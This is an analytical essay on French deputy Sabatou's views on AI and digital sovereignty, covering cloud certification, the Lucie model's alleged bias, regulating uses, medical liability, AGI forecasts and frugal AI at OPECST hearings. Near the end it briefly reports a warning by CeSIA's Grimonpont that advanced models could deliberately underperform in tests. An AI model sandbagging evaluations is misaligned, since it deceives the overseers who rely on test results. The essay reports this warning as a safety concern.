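Sabatou (2026), in *Recul en matière de souveraineté numérique*, criticised the European Commission over its planned security certificate for cloud services, the storage and computing power that organisations rent online. The Commission had decided not to require protection from foreign laws, even for the highest rating. Under the US Cloud Act, American authorities can demand data from American providers even when the data is in Europe. Sabatou asked how the government would keep sensitive data away from such providers, particularly through public contracts and SecNumCloud, France's own certificate. He was right to separate security from exposure to foreign law, because measures that keep intruders out don't cancel a legal order to the company holding the data.

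In an earlier question, Sabatou asked how the government would secure health data after hackers stole information on 33 million people from two platforms. He dated the attack to February 2023, but it happened in early 2024.

Other RN deputies take a similar line. Loubet asked how the government would deny the "trusted cloud" label to services that were not fully sovereign. In *Souveraineté en matière d’intelligence artificielle*, Lopez-Liguori accused Macron of begging the Emiratis and Canadians for the €109 billion of AI investment announced at the Paris summit. In the Souveraine Tech interview *La commande publique est un véritable levier pour le développement des entreprises*, he described an amendment that favoured French or European suppliers for the AI in smart cameras. Deputies from Macron's majority co-signed the amendment, and the Assembly adopted it during its work on the Olympics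 bill. Sabatou's position on sovereignty is thus close to his party's, and parts of it have support outside the RN.

In *Intégration effective des outils d'IA dans l'administration*, Sabatou (2026) turned to a subject closer to his old job. He called AI a major technological revolution and asked for a policy to integrate it into the work of the whole state, with monitoring to make departments more accountable to taxpayers. He did not discuss where the tools should come from. Quickly adopting the strongest models available across the civil service could deepen the dependence he complains about elsewhere.

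### His complaint about Lucie

In *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, Sabatou criticised the French language model Lucie for political bias. The French company Linagora led the project, with state money and support from the CNRS, the national research organisation. Lucie opened to the public on 23 January 2025 and went offline two days later, after users criticised its repeated mistakes. Sabatou accepted that such mistakes were normal in testing, but he complained that Lucie had defended communism and its totalitarian regimes, and he blamed programmers for writing this bias into the code.

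Bias usually gets into a language model through the patterns it learns from its training text and the further training and filters developers use to adjust its behaviour, rather than through opinions they write line by line. Developers' choices can tilt the answers, but Sabatou gave no evidence that Linagora had done this deliberately. He also complained that Lucie lacked filters on sensitive historical subjects, which suggests an unfinished product. His fellow rapporteur Chaize had explained bias better to OPECST two months earlier, saying that models reproduce the biases in their data and that people can add others when they adjust the models.

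Sabatou ended the question by asking how the ministry would take the 2024 report into account. He had written the report with a Socialist and a Republican, and was using it to support a complaint about left-wing bias in French research.

### Regulating uses, preferably worldwide

Sabatou argues for regulating how and why people use AI, not the technology itself. He gave OPECST the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video made with AI. He asked whether a watermark labelling them as artificial was enough, or whether the state should threaten people who spread them with penalties. In May 2024, France had already made it an offence to publish a deepfake of someone without their consent, unless it is obviously artificial or the publisher discloses that it is.

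The principle is harder to apply to a general model, which can help one person write a letter and another plan a cyberattack. The AI Act bases some duties on how a system is used, which fits Sabatou's approach. It also places extra duties on powerful general models, because some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its developer intended. Applied strictly, his principle would rule out those extra duties, though he did not call for their repeal.

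He expressed his preference for the UN over the EU in reply to the senator Anne-Catherine Loisier, who had warned against regulating too early and contrasted Europe with the United States, where companies find a market before the state sets rules. He agreed with her, and presumably thought that worldwide rules would put the same burden on everyone. But if Narassiguin was right to expect no binding global rules soon, waiting for the UN would mean years without binding rules, unless Europe or France acted first.

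She based her case for European standards on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Foreign companies had adapted to it to keep access to the European market, and she thought many American firms were quietly pleased because they could point to European rules to reassure their users. She admitted that AI moved faster than legislation and that the rules had to be flexible. The GDPR is good evidence that European law can change how foreign companies behave, but it is less reassuring about competition, since the American giants could afford to comply and still dominate the European market.

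Sabatou supports some European rules, and in his question about cloud services he asked for stricter ones. On 30 April 2026 he told OPECST that politicians should legislate on AI's consequences, even if that meant restricting its use, and noted that deepfakes had begun to affect some of his colleagues.

### Medicine and children

In Sabatou's view, medicine had long remained a craft in which doctors and surgeons had to make decisions alone. He told OPECST in 2024 that research now showed AI detecting tumours more effectively than doctors. Florence Lassarade, the senator he was answering, replied that she had asked about hospital software so outdated that hospitals couldn't benefit from AI. He went on to talk about public acceptance instead of the software.

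Sabatou argued that people find it hard to tolerate an error by a machine. He said driverless taxis had taken time to win acceptance in California, although he believed comparative studies would show that they had fewer accidents than other vehicles. He also asked who would be responsible if a machine made a bad medical decision, since a doctor's responsibility is simple to establish but AI often remains a black box.

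He left the question open. Ten days earlier, the EU had published a directive that partly answers it. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect if one is likely but too technical for the victim to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive. It doesn't settle when a doctor is at fault for following an AI's advice, or for ignoring it.

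He was more cautious about children. He thought the problem was what they did on screens, not the screens themselves. He praised EveryoneAI, a group of French researchers whom the rapporteurs had met in San Francisco, for its work on making educational apps suitable for different ages. According to Sabatou, the group had found that children who swam with whales in virtual reality believed they had really done it and remembered it as real. He considered regulation very important here because nobody knew the long-term effects.

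The whale example involves virtual reality, not AI, but the same reasoning would apply to both. Sabatou wanted rules before anyone had proved lasting harm, which is the opposite of his advice on industry. He could reconcile the two positions by treating an app for small children as a use of the technology. Even so, he accepted that early regulation is sometimes worth its drawbacks.

### Will AI progress slow down?

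Narassiguin, not Sabatou, presented the 2024 report's passage on existential risk to humanity from AI. She described AGI as an uncertain and distant possibility and considered other risks more urgent. Sabatou discussed AGI after Joël Bruneau, a deputy, asked whether an AI that could direct itself would still be a tool. He told OPECST that he still considered AI a tool, and compared it to phone functions such as speech recognition. This didn't really answer Bruneau, who was asking about future systems. Narassiguin said the question would arise if AGI came, and wanted to keep a human involved as a safeguard.

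Sabatou said there were two schools of thought on AGI, but he set out only the sceptical one. He said that Yann LeCun believed generative AI was reaching a ceiling, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was delaying new versions of ChatGPT, and that adding more data no longer had the same effect. He allowed that better architectures and algorithms might prevent a slowdown, and this proved to be the important part of his account. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

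At OPECST's hearing on 2 April 2026, he described progress on most benchmarks as exponential, thanks in particular to reasoning models. He asked the experts whether it would level off, this time citing both sides. LeCun had told the rapporteurs that people who kept digging would eventually hit a layer of granite, while Yoshua Bengio thought AGI could arrive very soon.

None of the experts gave a firm forecast. Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, said language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing research institute, said they had gone from student to researcher level in mathematics in a year. Ponce thought further progress would require new inventions, and the philosopher Daniel Andler warned that researchers can't overcome every obstacle. Piednoir thought AI might help to prove some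 very old conjectures. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that Claude had helped to find. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

When he presented the hearing's joint conclusions to OPECST on 30 April, Sabatou called the term "reasoning models" misleading because the models produced only an illusion of mathematical reasoning. Two of the experts had made the same point. Calling it an illusion describes how the models work but doesn't limit what they can achieve, since a computer can check a finished proof however a model found it.

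He also said that these models beat all others by several orders of magnitude on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. This exaggerates a real advance. On the original version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles, and the company's reasoning model o3 solved 76% to 88%.

### Is frugal AI an excuse?

At OPECST's April hearing, Sabatou asked about "frugal" AI, which uses less data, computing power and energy. The experts all supported it. He said he understood the environmental case but wondered whether frugality was also an excuse for the gap between French or European investment and the gigantic sums spent in the United States.

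Five of them replied. Pérez said that robots, vehicles and devices for disabled people needed small models, because they couldn't depend on a large one running in a distant data centre. Ponce found relying on ever more data scientifically unattractive. Gerbeau took frugality to mean accepting that energy is limited and using centuries of accumulated knowledge. Raja Chatila, a member of the Office's scientific council, pointed out that the brain runs on a few dozen watts.

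Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, conceded the most, explaining that a model has to learn language from as many examples as possible and that this stage cannot be frugal. Developers can then specialise the model for one job and remove knowledge it doesn't need, such as American basketball scores in a retailer's chatbot. But a small model therefore often depends on someone having paid for a large one. If only American and Chinese companies can afford the first stage, frugality won't make France independent, so Sabatou's suspicion was at least partly justified.

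He apologised for teasing them and asked whether France should develop its own AI for each scientific speciality. Gerbeau had warned that Prism, OpenAI's writing tool for researchers, could give the company access to ongoing research. Pérez saw no need for national tools and preferred open-source ones. Gerbeau wanted Europe to build alternatives so that researchers had a choice. Sabatou also asked Simon whether checking a model's output with logical rules would end hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Simon thought this could work for precise scientific questions, such as how two medicines interact, but not for ordinary language.

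Four weeks later, on 30 April, Sabatou defended frugal AI himself, telling OPECST that it was a very good solution in its own right and that France should use it to stand out. He wanted public contracts to reward low pollution and energy use, which he expected to favour French products over American ones. Such criteria would be easier to justify under European procurement law than an open preference for French companies. They would help French companies only if their products actually used less energy, and American companies make small models too.

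At the same meeting, Arnaud Saint-Martin, an LFI deputy, criticised Campus IA, a giant data centre planned in his constituency with €35 billion from Abu Dhabi. Sabatou shared his dislike of gigantic projects and suggested putting smaller data centres in towns, where their waste heat could warm homes cheaply.

He and Narassiguin made seven joint recommendations, which the Office adopted unanimously. Sabatou presented the first three: closer links between public research and companies, a wide range of basic research, and frugal AI as a route to sovereignty. Narassiguin presented the other four, on energy, training, employees' unauthorised use of AI, and strict enforcement of French and European rules.

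Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, had called for that kind of enforcement at OPECST's April hearing. He argued that Europe should set standards for the world instead of trying to match American spending. He warned that AI could help people create pathogens, and that advanced models could deliberately underperform in tests. Narassiguin led that part of the hearing, and Sabatou did not question Grimonpont. Grimonpont also wanted a binding treaty against the most dangerous uses and capabilities of AI, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but the rapporteurs did not recommend one.
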